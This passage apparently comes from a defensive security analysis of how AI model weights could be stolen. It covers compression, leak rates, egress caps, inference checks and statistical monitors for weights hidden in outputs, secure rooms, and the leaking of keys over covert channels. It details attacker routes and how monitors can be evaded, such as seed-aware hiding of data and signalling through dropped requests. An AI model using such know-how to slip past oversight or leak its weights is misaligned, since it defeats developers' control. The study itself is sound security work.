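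The claim of 16-fold compression is based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold. Its exam score fell by only 1.6 points, but its loss rose by 0.41, so its uncertainty about each next word grew by about half. Calling that "minimal" seems to understate it. The further training used to repair the model took about 0.01% as much data as the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same further training, so the repair did not supply the knowledge.

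The larger of the two models fared worse, losing 22 points on the exam at 11-fold compression. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much further training as the smaller model, so the comparison is not fair, and a thief with more computing power might recover more of the lost performance. But no measured result shows a large model still performing well after 16-fold compression, let alone 100-fold.

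The figure of 160 comes from a different kind of test. Brown and colleagues compressed the 70 billion weights of Llama-3-70B, measured their average distance from the originals, and found almost no deterioration down to 0.1 bits per weight. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations. A small average error is encouraging for a thief, but it doesn't show whether the model still works, because a few badly distorted weights might cause most of the damage. Based on these errors, they also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. That hypothesis is reasonable, and worrying for a developer with a trillion-weight model, but it needs a direct test.

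There is another reason to discount the ratios. Brown and colleagues start from weights of 16 bits each, and some developers now publish much more compact checkpoints. Kimi K3 uses a four-bit format for its weights, according to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), and its file size works out at about 4.5 bits per weight. The DeepSeek model comes to 4.2. Much of the saving has already happened before the thief arrives, so it is safer to calculate with

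leak time = number of weights × bits per weight / rate.

At 5 kb/s, Kimi K3 would take 79 years to leak in its published form. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, the level at which the small Qwen2 model held up on the exam, it would take 20 years. At 0.1 bits per weight, it would take 21 months. A facility-wide limit of 5 kb/s would therefore protect a model of this size against the compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated, but would leave no margin against the compression they only suspect is possible. With 1,000 channels of 100 bits per second each, the three times would be four years, one year and one month.

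Brown and colleagues' headline result is that compression cuts the time needed to steal a model from months to days. They assume that the thief hides the weights of a 3.6-terabyte model in its answers to accounts the thief controls, and that the weights are compressed 32-fold. For a service that produces only text, their upper estimates imply that the theft would take 16 years without compression and six months with it. The drop from months to days occurs when each user also generates an image every day, because the service then sends out far more data, and in this scenario that rate matters as much as the compression.

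Developers can do little to make a model harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the compressed file grew by 3% to 10%, which would lengthen a 20-year leak to at most 22 years.

### The chance of catching a slow leak

Leak time matters partly because a longer leak gives the developer more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability p of detection per day, so a leak that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. They set p to 0.1%, assuming the thief takes care to keep the risk low.

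At 5 kb/s, an uncompressed terabyte takes about 18,500 days to leak, and the chance of going undetected for that long is around one in a hundred million. With 16-fold compression, the leak takes 1,157 days and succeeds 31% of the time. With 100-fold compression, it takes 185 days and succeeds 83% of the time. If better monitoring raises the daily chance of detection to 1%, the leak almost always fails with 16-fold compression and succeeds about 16% of the time with 100-fold compression.

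An important limitation of the model, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge, is that the risk of detection does not rise when the thief does more. A thousand channels running at once should be easier to notice than one, at least where the log records them, so a shorter leak may help the thief less than the model predicts. However, the chance of detecting a channel inside a GPU may be close to 0% per day, in which case a longer leak would not help the developer catch the thief.

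Brown and colleagues also tried to make long leaks fail by periodically changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces leaked in different weeks would not fit together. They found that an attacker could easily undo the change for a single layer, but that recovering all the layers at once was much harder. An attacker who can keep an old copy of the checkpoint on the cluster can avoid the problem by sending every piece from that copy, so the developer would also have to watch for Secret files that nobody should still need.

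## Limits on outgoing data at AI developers

A developer needs a channel's rate to calculate how long a leak would take, but cannot measure the rate of a channel it has not found. An egress limit caps the amount of data that may leave a protected system in a given time, so it also caps the rate of every leak that uses the network, whether or not the developer knows about it.

### What a cap does and does not bound

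Suppose all the servers holding a one-terabyte checkpoint share one link to the outside, and a device on that link lets through at most 10 gigabytes per day. A message of n bits can take at most 2^n forms, so it can give its receiver at most n bits of information. Leaking the uncompressed checkpoint therefore takes at least 100 days.

The 44 Mb/s channel on the H100 could still move the weights from a high process to a low one in about two days, but the low process would then have to send them over the capped link. A thousand parallel channels would not speed up the leak, because they would all share the same 10-gigabyte cap. Hiding the data in permitted messages would not help either, because hidden bits also count towards the cap.

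The cap has to count everything a receiver can observe, including the timing of packets as well as their contents. On a link with one slot for a packet every millisecond, a sender can convey up to 1,000 bits per second by using or skipping each slot. That adds only about 11 megabytes per day, which makes little difference to leaking a model checkpoint but is more than enough to leak a key. The device could close this channel by filling every empty slot with a dummy packet.

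Several kinds of loss remain outside the cap:

- Data can leave by another route, such as radio signals, power cables or a drive in someone's pocket.
- Other sites may hold copies of the same checkpoint. If ten sites each allow 10 gigabytes per day, a thief who controls all of them needs ten days.
- An intruder can use the model where it is, without taking the weights.
- Small secrets fit easily within the allowance. At 10 gigabytes per day, a 256-bit key gets out in about 0.3 milliseconds.

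### Greenblatt's proposal

A developer cannot cap outgoing data below the amount it has to send to customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post by Rinberg (2026), discusses a proposal that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made in 2024. Greenblatt compared the size of a developer's best model with the size of all the text the model would ever write.

Greenblatt counted output in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. He reasoned that if customers wanted vastly more output than the amount of text used in training, the developer would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. A model's lifetime output would therefore probably be at most 10 to 100 times its training text, and perhaps much less. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model has one weight for every 20 tokens of training text, so the upper limit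 is 2,000 tokens per weight. Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens generated might be in the same range as the number of weights, which holds only if output stays well below that limit.

Greenblatt also proposed using a weaker model to compress the legitimate text output before it left the data centre. A copy of that model outside would decompress it. Prompts would not count towards the limit on outgoing data, because they are sent into the data centre.

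In one worked example, a future 100-terabyte model writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. If the text compresses to 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model. At 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the model. A small experiment achieved less than 1 bit per token, but its results suggested that reaching 0.1 would need further measures.

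Greenblatt gave limiting outgoing data about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the data centre physically. He later became somewhat less optimistic because developers had turned to smaller models. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, far smaller than the 100 terabytes he imagined. Even the 10 terabytes of well-compressed books would be more than six times its size.

### Anthropic's egress controls

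Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the controls preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new measures. The document gives no rate, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough, over time, that a thief would have great difficulty taking the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's infrastructure. This aim is less demanding than making a theft last for years. If a security team needs two days to notice and stop a leak, the cap for a one-terabyte model must be below 500 gigabytes per day. This protection depends on the team noticing the leak, whereas a cap low enough to make the leak take years protects the weights even if nobody notices.

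Anthropic reported that introducing the controls had already forced it to understand how data leaves its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to threats. It also saw the controls as preparation for possibly moving the model weights to networks with no outside connection. The security standard behind these measures concentrates on weights, and Anthropic said its wider security programme covers other intellectual property. The standard does not aim to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

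Anthropic has since kept working on related tools. Its employee Keri Warr co-wrote research papers on text compression and output checking that appeared between November 2025 and October 2026. The papers show what a developer could add to a cap on outgoing data, but they do not include the limits Anthropic enforces.

### A day's output compared with the model

Rinberg's estimate is much less favourable than Greenblatt's. He estimates that OpenAI outputs about one terabyte of text per day and that a leading model is about one terabyte in size. On these figures, a cap just high enough to serve customers would allow the whole model to be sent out in a day. Over six months of service at that rate, the model's total output would be about 180 times its size.

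The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens per day in November 2025. Rinberg converts the trillion tokens to 500 gigabytes at two bytes per token, assumes half are output, and multiplies by four for OpenAI. But a trillion tokens at two bytes each is two terabytes. With that correction, the same steps give four terabytes of output per day, enough to carry a one-terabyte model in six hours.

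A commenter reached a similar range from other figures. Google processed about a quadrillion tokens per month in July 2025. If a tenth were output, that would be about seven terabytes per day, or 700 gigabytes for each of ten data centres. Allowing for growth since then, the commenter suggested that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes per day and that a model's size falls in the same range. Rinberg largely agreed. None of these numbers comes from a developer's own account of its outgoing traffic, so they are evidence of little more than that a data centre's daily output and a model may be similar in size.

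Another commenter objected that someone would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. Rinberg accepted that a thief might get only part of the traffic. With 10% of it, the theft would take ten days instead of one.

In the other direction, the cap has to leave room for busy periods. Rinberg suggests a "token bucket", a standard method in which unused allowance accumulates up to a maximum. (These tokens are units of allowance, not words.) If the allowance grows at rate r and the bucket holds at most B, the most that can leave in time T is

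B + rT.

If a token bucket has a refill rate r of one terabyte per day and a capacity B of 100 gigabytes, at most 1.1 terabytes can leave in a day, however uneven the traffic. The capacity must be much smaller than the model checkpoint, or a thief could wait for the bucket to fill and take the whole checkpoint at once.

The small private add-ons mentioned earlier get much less protection. Rinberg calculates that if a team sends out one gigabyte per day, a thief could take a 100-megabyte add-on in 2.4 hours.

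### Compressing what customers receive

Language models are good at compressing text because they predict it well. In arithmetic coding, a token that the model gave probability p takes about −log2 p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The receiver runs the same model to make the same predictions, and uses them with the bits to recover the exact text.

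*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested text compression on real chatbot conversations. An open model with seven billion weights compressed the text to 18% of its original size. Adding a small adapter trained on the conversation's topic halved that to 9%. When the system chose the adapter from the prompt alone, the figure was 10%.

Other methods change the text. On competition mathematics problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible reduced the compressed size from 7.3% to 3.9%. In the most extreme method, which sends no text, a small model, Claude Haiku, attempts the problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. The larger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. A copy of Haiku inside the data centre can work out the same questions, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave.

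The table assumes one terabyte of text per day, a one-terabyte model, and a cap exactly equal to the compressed output.

| Method | Text tested | Size after compression | Time to leak the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 100% | 1 day |
| Small model | Chatbot conversations | 18% | 5.6 days |
| Small model with the right adapter | Chatbot conversations | 9% | 11 days |
| Small model | Competition mathematics | 7.3% | 14 days |
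| Brief rewrite, then small model | Competition mathematics | 3.9% | 26 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Competition mathematics | 0.06% | 4.6 years |

If the true output is four terabytes per day, all these times are a quarter as long, and the exact methods would give a developer about three days at best. Three days could be enough for a security team that responds quickly, but it is much less than the two years after which a stolen model might no longer be worth having.

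The method in the last row usually fails. On the mathematics problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, the ten answers led Haiku to a correct solution only 6.9% of the time. When Haiku answered its own questions, it succeeded 10.8% of the time, so Opus's answers appear to have added nothing. They helped more on some other tests, such as geometry problems, where the success rate rose from 28% to 37%. Even these results may overstate how well the method works, because Opus could see the correct solution while answering, which it could not do with a customer's question. Rinberg says in his blog post that the method is not ready for production.

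The methods that keep the text intact require both copies of the small model to calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different hardware or a different mix of requests can change the results slightly, and one mismatch can make the rest of a response unreadable. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using identical hardware and software at both ends, or sending a few extra bits to correct the differences, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

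They also warn that thieves can use the same compression techniques, so a stolen document would use up less of the cap. This makes little difference to the protection of weights, which don't compress like text, but it weakens the protection of written research. Text compression also doesn't shrink images.

### Checking outputs for hidden data

A thief who uses the link's full capacity to send out weights will disrupt the service and probably attract attention. A more patient thief could take over the servers that run the model and hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A filter that looks for improbable text, like the one Karvonen proposed, can miss the hidden data because the altered answers can still read naturally.

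In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose checking how the servers produced each answer. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. If the server sent a different token, it may have been hiding data. The check takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because a model can process a finished text in parallel, typically 3 to 10 times as fast as it can write one.

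Small numerical differences between computers also cause mismatches when no one is stealing data, and a thief can hide some data among them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, on a model with 30 billion weights, their method limits hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of output per day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

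The stated rate of false alarms is below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, so the number of honest results that staff might have to investigate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The method does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted computer would then produce the same output. The developer must also keep the checking computer out of the thief's reach.

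Checking and compression protect against different thieves, so their benefits do not multiply. If text is compressed to 9% of its original size, a thief who doesn't mind being detected can send 90 gigabytes per day and needs 11 days. The check limits a thief who wants to stay hidden to about 5 gigabytes per day. Exact compression does not lower that limit, because it preserves every word of the altered answers.

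### Weak evidence over many answers

A single mismatch is weak evidence of exfiltration, and a system that raises an alarm at every suspicious token will eventually flag an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes how to combine evidence from many answers while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

They first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches of a suspicious kind, and calculate a cautious upper bound q on that rate. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

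1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer is suspicious and 0 if it is not, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. If 40% are suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 19 answers.

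Ville's inequality implies that an honest server's score has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low, for a total of 1%. The guarantee applies only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to measure q. After a change, the developer may have to measure q again.

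They tested the monitor on four open models, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each setting. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch, because it could imitate the honest mismatches more closely. The monitor caught every sequence at about 0.026 bits per token on one model, but none at 0.030 on another. At 0.030 bits per token, a service producing 500 billion tokens a day would leak about 1.9 gigabytes daily. Leaking a terabyte would take about 17 months, or just over four months if the service produced four times as much text. Keeping the seed from the servers that generate the answers would make the monitor much more effective, but those servers normally need it to choose their tokens.

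In the same tests, the 2025 method missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed and raised false alarms on nearly all the honest sequences. But its designers had not said how to combine results over time, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues added a rule that raised an alarm at the first token in the most serious category. The comparison shows that this rule works poorly, but provides less evidence about the original method of scoring tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that slow leaks within the limits of detection could still carry small secrets.

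### The SL5 standard

The most detailed published design for an egress limit is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states. SL5 is the highest of five security levels for AI models that RAND, a US research organisation, defined in 2024. Security at this level should plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber organisations. The draft sets out requirements that developers would have to start preparing for years in advance. The task force behind it wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

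The standard adds its own guidance to controls from the NIST catalogue. It places every system that needs direct access to the protected weights in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network within a single building. The enclave belongs to a larger protected network that has no connection to the outside world. The relevant control, SC-7(10) on preventing data theft, requires hardware to limit the rate at which data leaves each enclave. The limit should make stealing the weights infeasible even if every attempt goes undetected. The draft's communications controls do not include SC-31, the NIST control for covert channels.

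SC-7(10) relies on the assumption that the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where this is false, the developer needs other controls. On Rinberg's figures, it would be false for a large public service, whose daily output may match or exceed the size of its model. The assumption is much more plausible for the standard's main intended setting, a laboratory that uses its best models internally to automate research and has no public users on the protected network.

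The draft suggests several ways to keep the output small. A developer can put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave, or remove the model's working notes from its answers before the answers leave. The model can also send out just the plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside the enclave run it.

Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, saying that it should depend on the size of the model and the threats the organisation expects. An organisation can calculate a starting point by dividing the data a thief must move by the time the weights have to stay safe. The table does this for a one-terabyte model and two years. It also shows how much text would fit within the limit, at two bytes per token or compressed to 9% of that.

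| Smallest useful copy of the model | Limit per day | Tokens per day, uncompressed | Tokens per day, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1.4 gigabytes | 685 million | 7.6 billion |
| 16 times smaller | 86 megabytes | 43 million | 480 million |
| 100 times smaller | 14 megabytes | 6.8 million | 76 million |

A laboratory with 1,000 researchers could give each about 43,000 uncompressed tokens per day under the middle limit, roughly half a short novel. That seems workable for people reading answers, but perhaps not for automated research systems that exchange large amounts of code and data. Multiple enclaves with copies of the same model have to share the limit.

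The standard's contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. A contributor's inclusion is also not evidence that their employer enforces such a cap.

The cap also conflicts with training a model across several sites, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible, and mention daily deliveries of training updates as a speculative alternative. A single drive could carry a whole checkpoint past the rate limiter, so the security of these transfers would depend on the encryption keys and the people handling the drives.

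## Channels operated by people

A rate limiter on a network link cannot stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building. Mandatory labels offer little help either, because they restrict only programs. A cleared employee can read a Secret document and repeat its contents to a friend without any program breaking a rule.

In a human-operated channel, a person moves the information by reading, typing, speaking, taking photographs or carrying storage media. These channels stay open even if a developer gives every label its own hardware, so the claim that a checkpoint is too large to leak has to hold for them too.

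### Why the 1993 guide leaves out administrators

Gligor's guide leaves out channels that only trusted administrators could exploit, because administrators have more effective ways to disclose secrets. For example, an administrator who can copy a checkpoint from a backup gains nothing by leaking it at 50 bits per second by filling and freeing disk space.

This limit is sensible for a covert channel analysis, but a developer could follow the guide exactly and still produce a list that omits the fastest way to take data out of the building. An AI company may also have less reason to trust its administrators than the military has to trust its own. Thiergart and colleagues call private-sector vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need government involvement to screen staff well enough. The RAND (2024) report that defined the five security levels includes disgruntled employees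 among the attackers that a developer must withstand from level 3 upwards.

### Rates for eyes, voice, hands and memory

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speakers of very different languages convey information at about the same average rate, 39 bits per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French national research organisation CNRS, explains the calculation. A syllable carries 5 bits if it picks out one of 32 possibilities and 8 bits if it picks out one of 256, and the 17 languages studied fall between these values. Multiplying the bits per syllable by the syllables per second gives nearly the same result for each language. To reach 39 bits per second, a speaker needs about 7.8 syllables per second at 5 bits per syllable, but only about 4.9 at 8 bits.

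A model's weights would be slower to read aloud than ordinary sentences, because they look like random numbers. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so someone who reads out three digits per second conveys about 10 bits per second. The figure of 39 bits per second therefore overestimates how fast a thief could leak weights by reading them aloud.

RAND estimates that a researcher can take in no more than about 100 bits per second by reading. The researcher must then remember the data or pass it on, which is slower.

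The remaining rates in the table are rough assumptions rather than measurements. They are based on an employee copying random characters from a set of 32, so each character carries 5 bits. The typing rate of four characters per second is about 48 words per minute, and the handwriting rate of two per second is about 24. Most people would be slower with random characters. A working year is 1,800 hours, or 225 days of eight hours.

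| Method | Rate | Total in a working year | Working years for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from a screen | 100 bits per second | 81 megabytes | 12,000 |
| Speaking | 39 bits per second | 32 megabytes | 32,000 |
| Typing | 20 bits per second | 16 megabytes | 62,000 |
| Copying by hand | 10 bits per second | 8 megabytes | 120,000 |
| Memorising 100 characters per day | 500 bits per day | 14 kilobytes | 71 million |

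The conclusion for a whole checkpoint would hold even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten. Someone with a hundred times the assumed memory would still carry out only 1.4 megabytes per year. None of these rates exceeds 100 bits per second, the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate.

Compression and accomplices do not change the result much. Nobody has shown that 100-fold compression works well on a large model, and even a checkpoint compressed that much would take one speaker about 320 working years to read aloud. Fifty employees reading different parts of it full-time would need more than six years. They would also have to avoid mistakes or repeat enough data to correct them, and all 50 would have to keep the secret.

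Size gives much less protection to the small private add-ons described earlier. Leaking a 10-megabyte add-on would take about 14 weeks of full-time speaking, which the yearly totals do not rule out.

### When a device does the carrying

These rates apply only if every bit has to pass through someone's eyes, hands, voice or memory. A recorder at the other end of a telephone call doesn't raise the rate, because the speaker is still the slowest step. But if the employee carries a drive, or a machine records the screen, the device sets the rate because the data no longer has to pass through the employee's senses or memory.

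Copying a one-terabyte checkpoint to a drive at 1 gigabit per second takes 2.2 hours, and carrying the drive out takes a few minutes. Reading the same file aloud would take 32,000 working years. A security plan that treats insiders as a single slow channel could therefore underestimate their bandwidth by a factor of tens of millions.

Two early leaks of AI models involved people who had the model files. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish discuss them in an opinion piece on security for external auditors of AI models. In January 2024, a model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral. Mistral had reportedly shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them released it. Meta had meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the message board 4chan a week after its announcement.

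Reading the Mistral model aloud, at one byte per weight, would have taken one person about 2,200 working years. Its size gave no protection because the recipients had it in a form computers could copy.

### Terminals that only display

One way to keep people at human speed is to let them see results without giving them a file. Volkov and colleagues propose locked-down laptops for this purpose. The laptops have no USB ports, printer output or external display connection, and their operating system does little more than log the user in and connect to the company's research system. The company can also watch for unusual activity and lock the laptops remotely.

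Volkov and colleagues describe a screen and keyboard as "human-bandwidth" access, which is accurate only if no device is recording the screen. A screen can show far more than anyone can read, so a display-only terminal outside a controlled room still needs a limit on how much data it receives.

RAND's level 3 includes such a limit. Approved researchers may run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns results at a capped rate, for example 400 kilobytes per hour. That is about 890 bits per second, or nine times the reading speed that RAND assumes. A device that continuously recorded everything the server returned would collect 3.5 gigabytes in a year and would need about 285 years to collect a terabyte.

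Another of RAND's examples is much looser, with a quota of 1 gigabyte per month for each researcher. RAND suggests a hard limit on accounts, for example 50. Thieves who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes in a year and the whole terabyte of weights in 20 months. RAND's stated aim is to keep total output below about 1% of the weights per year, which for a model of this size is 10 gigabytes, or 200 megabytes for each of 50 researchers.

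Even that stricter allowance is more than twice the 81 megabytes a researcher could read in a working year. A developer can therefore meet the 1% aim and still give people as much text as they can read, provided the system sends it efficiently. The quota of 1 gigabyte per month would suit a model many times larger.

RAND also recommends counting the weights at four bits each and then treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, because a thief might need only part of it. If a terabyte checkpoint were treated as 100 gigabytes, the 1% aim would allow each of the 50 researchers 20 megabytes per year. That is a quarter of what they could read, so the cap would begin to restrict ordinary work.

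Many employees do not need this much access. RAND's strictest interface returns only the model's output, or the limited data that researchers need to adjust its behaviour. The security team has to review each function that touches the weights, because even one that looks harmless may be enough to copy them. For instance, someone can extract the whole model by repeatedly running a function that reads a single weight.

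### Reading rooms and removable media

Some research, such as studying how a model works internally, requires free access to the weights. RAND suggests doing this work in an isolated room at level 3. Engineers inside can run any code and produce unlimited output, but the computers have no outside network and no working USB or Bluetooth connections. Security staff stop anyone from bringing storage or other electronic devices in or out.

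RAND's design assumes that people can carry little data in memory, on paper or by other non-digital means. The yearly totals above support this for memory and handwriting. Printed paper holds more, but not enough to matter for a checkpoint. If a page holds 3,000 characters, 500 pages carry about a megabyte, as much as six weeks of copying by hand. Volkov and colleagues favour a stricter room that no paper may enter or leave, which would do more to protect documents than weights.

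Their model is the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), the kind of secure room intelligence agencies use. Visitors normally hand over their phones and belongings at the door. The room blocks sound and radio signals, guards protect it, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices.

Thiergart and colleagues build the SL5 standard around similar spaces, which they call Red Zones. Every system with network access to protected information must be inside one. The standard prohibits wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment in these zones, and requires staff to remove or disable the wireless parts of any other machine. People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow an authorised colleague in. The zones have no windows unless safety rules require them.

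The draft has no specific rules for removable media or display-only terminals, so a laboratory would have to take those rules from other standards. The laboratory could not ban removable media, because the draft relies on encrypted drives for large transfers.

At RAND's level 4, staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the protected machines, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy glue. No one may bring phones, laptops or USB sticks near the machines. At level 5, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, including documents. Staff encrypt the approved data and carry it on media that are easy to destroy and hold at most 1% of the model's weights, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Optical discs might be suitable.

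RAND adds a monthly limit of 50 gigabytes for all routes together, including drives and paper, which limits on network traffic alone would miss. A thief could still move a terabyte out within this limit in 20 months, which is less than the two years for which a stolen model might stay valuable. With 16-fold compression, it would take less than six weeks. For a model of this size, the limit protects the weights mainly because a thief would need to get many shipments past the reviewers.

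### Access for two people at a time

A lone employee in a secure room could still bring in a device that the search at the door missed. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort. Someone with that clearance must continuously supervise everyone else, including suppliers, and staff log all their activities.

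Thiergart and colleagues also ask for two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. A system can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. If one employee in a hundred were willing to help a thief, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be willing about one time in 10,000. The risk is higher if employees can choose their partners or recruit each other, so NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty.

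RAND sets a stricter requirement for two people acting together. Its level 4 design uses guards and electronic systems to ensure that even two people together cannot reach the machines without further approval. RAND also reduces the number of people who could cooperate. From level 3, at most 50 people may use the isolated room, and at most 20 may copy the weights.

A second person can notice a camera or a drive, but cannot see what a colleague is memorising. The remaining protections against leaks through memory and speech are choosing staff carefully and limiting what each of them knows. Thiergart and colleagues add interviews with references, closer monitoring for the most sensitive jobs, and restrictions that continue after an employee leaves.

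These controls also weaken Gligor's reason for leaving administrators out of a covert channel analysis. Once an administrator needs a colleague's approval to copy a checkpoint and cannot bring in a drive, a channel through a shared GPU might become the easiest remaining way to leak it. A developer that adopts these controls should therefore include administrators in its analysis.

### Evidence that the controls work

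The argument from human speed is strong because people cannot speak or write millions of times faster than they do now, whether or not they are honest. It is uncertain whether the controls keep devices out, and the published support for that is mostly expert opinion.

RAND drew its recommendations largely from interviews with 32 specialists in security and AI. The specialists broadly agreed about the two lowest security levels but disagreed sharply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and whether output limits work at all. The most controversial measures at the higher levels were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

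Volkov and colleagues point out that the nuclear, aerospace and intelligence sectors routinely use secure rooms. This shows that organisations can work with such rooms, but not how many leaks the rooms prevent. The effect on an auditor's productivity is also unknown, and Volkov and colleagues leave open for later work whether it would fall by 20% or by a factor of ten.

RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, other people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report what they see, although the figure covers only employees who were caught, and in most of those cases nobody had noticed anything.

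A trusted team could test this more directly by trying to get data out. RAND recommends such attempts from level 4, both through software and by people looking for creative routes, along with tests of the building's physical security. The most useful result would be how often a search at the door misses a hidden device, but neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues give a figure. RAND warns that making sure people are not carrying digital technology may become harder over time, so a developer that relies on a reading room would have to repeat these tests as devices become smaller.

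## Secrets small enough for a slow channel

A search at the door of a reading room may find a hidden drive, but it cannot find an encryption key that an employee has memorised. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal digits, so an employee could memorise it within a day at the rate of 100 characters per day assumed earlier.

Limits on outgoing data work only if the secret is large. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, people have proposed such limits because the weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. A one-terabyte checkpoint is about 31 billion times the size of a 256-bit key, so a limit that delays the checkpoint for decades can let the key through almost immediately.

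### How fast a key leaks

A 256-bit key leaks in 43 minutes at 0.1 bits per second, the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. It leaks in 4 minutes 16 seconds at 1 bit per second, the highest rate the Orange Book accepts in most environments, and in less than 3 seconds at 100 bits per second. It would leak in about a twentieth of a second at the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate in a monitored data centre.

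Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts of model weights by speed. A fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene, an intermediate one takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. At 1 bit per second, stealing a checkpoint is extremely slow, but stealing a key is fast enough that a security team would have only about four minutes to notice the leak.

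Slowing every channel enough to protect a key may not be possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers a device that monitors traffic into and out of an AI cluster, and calls trying to stop every bit "likely futile". According to the paper, one of the channels likely to remain is for the cluster to signal by ignoring certain requests, with the missing responses attributed to faulty hardware.

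Suppose the cluster ignores one request in a thousand and a malicious program chooses which. Each request can then carry up to 0.0114 bits, by the earlier formula for H(p). About 22,500 requests could carry a 256-bit key, and only about 22 of them would fail. Genuine failures would add noise, so an attacker would need more requests, but a busy service might handle that many in minutes.

### An encrypted copy and its key

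Developers encrypt backups and the drives that carry checkpoints between sites so that a thief cannot read them. Because these copies are encrypted, developers may guard them less carefully than the servers that run the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that organisations may not monitor or secure backups as thoroughly as the main copy.

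An attacker could exploit this in four steps:

1. Steal an encrypted backup by a fast route, for example by taking a drive or by copying the file from a storage provider.
2. Keep the file, which is useless for now because no computer could try all 2^256 possible keys.
3. Have a Trojan horse in a Secret program find the key in memory and signal it to an Unclassified program through a shared disk or GPU.
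4. Decrypt the backup somewhere else.

The slow channel only has to carry the 256-bit key instead of the 8 trillion bits of data it encrypts. The theft of the encrypted data and the leak of the key can happen months apart, in either order.

This attack works only if the encrypted copy leaves by a route the egress limit does not cover. If every copy is behind the limited link, the encrypted file takes at least as long to leave as the original, and may take much longer because a thief cannot compress encrypted data. A developer should therefore treat encrypted backups as part of what the limit protects, even if they are in another building.

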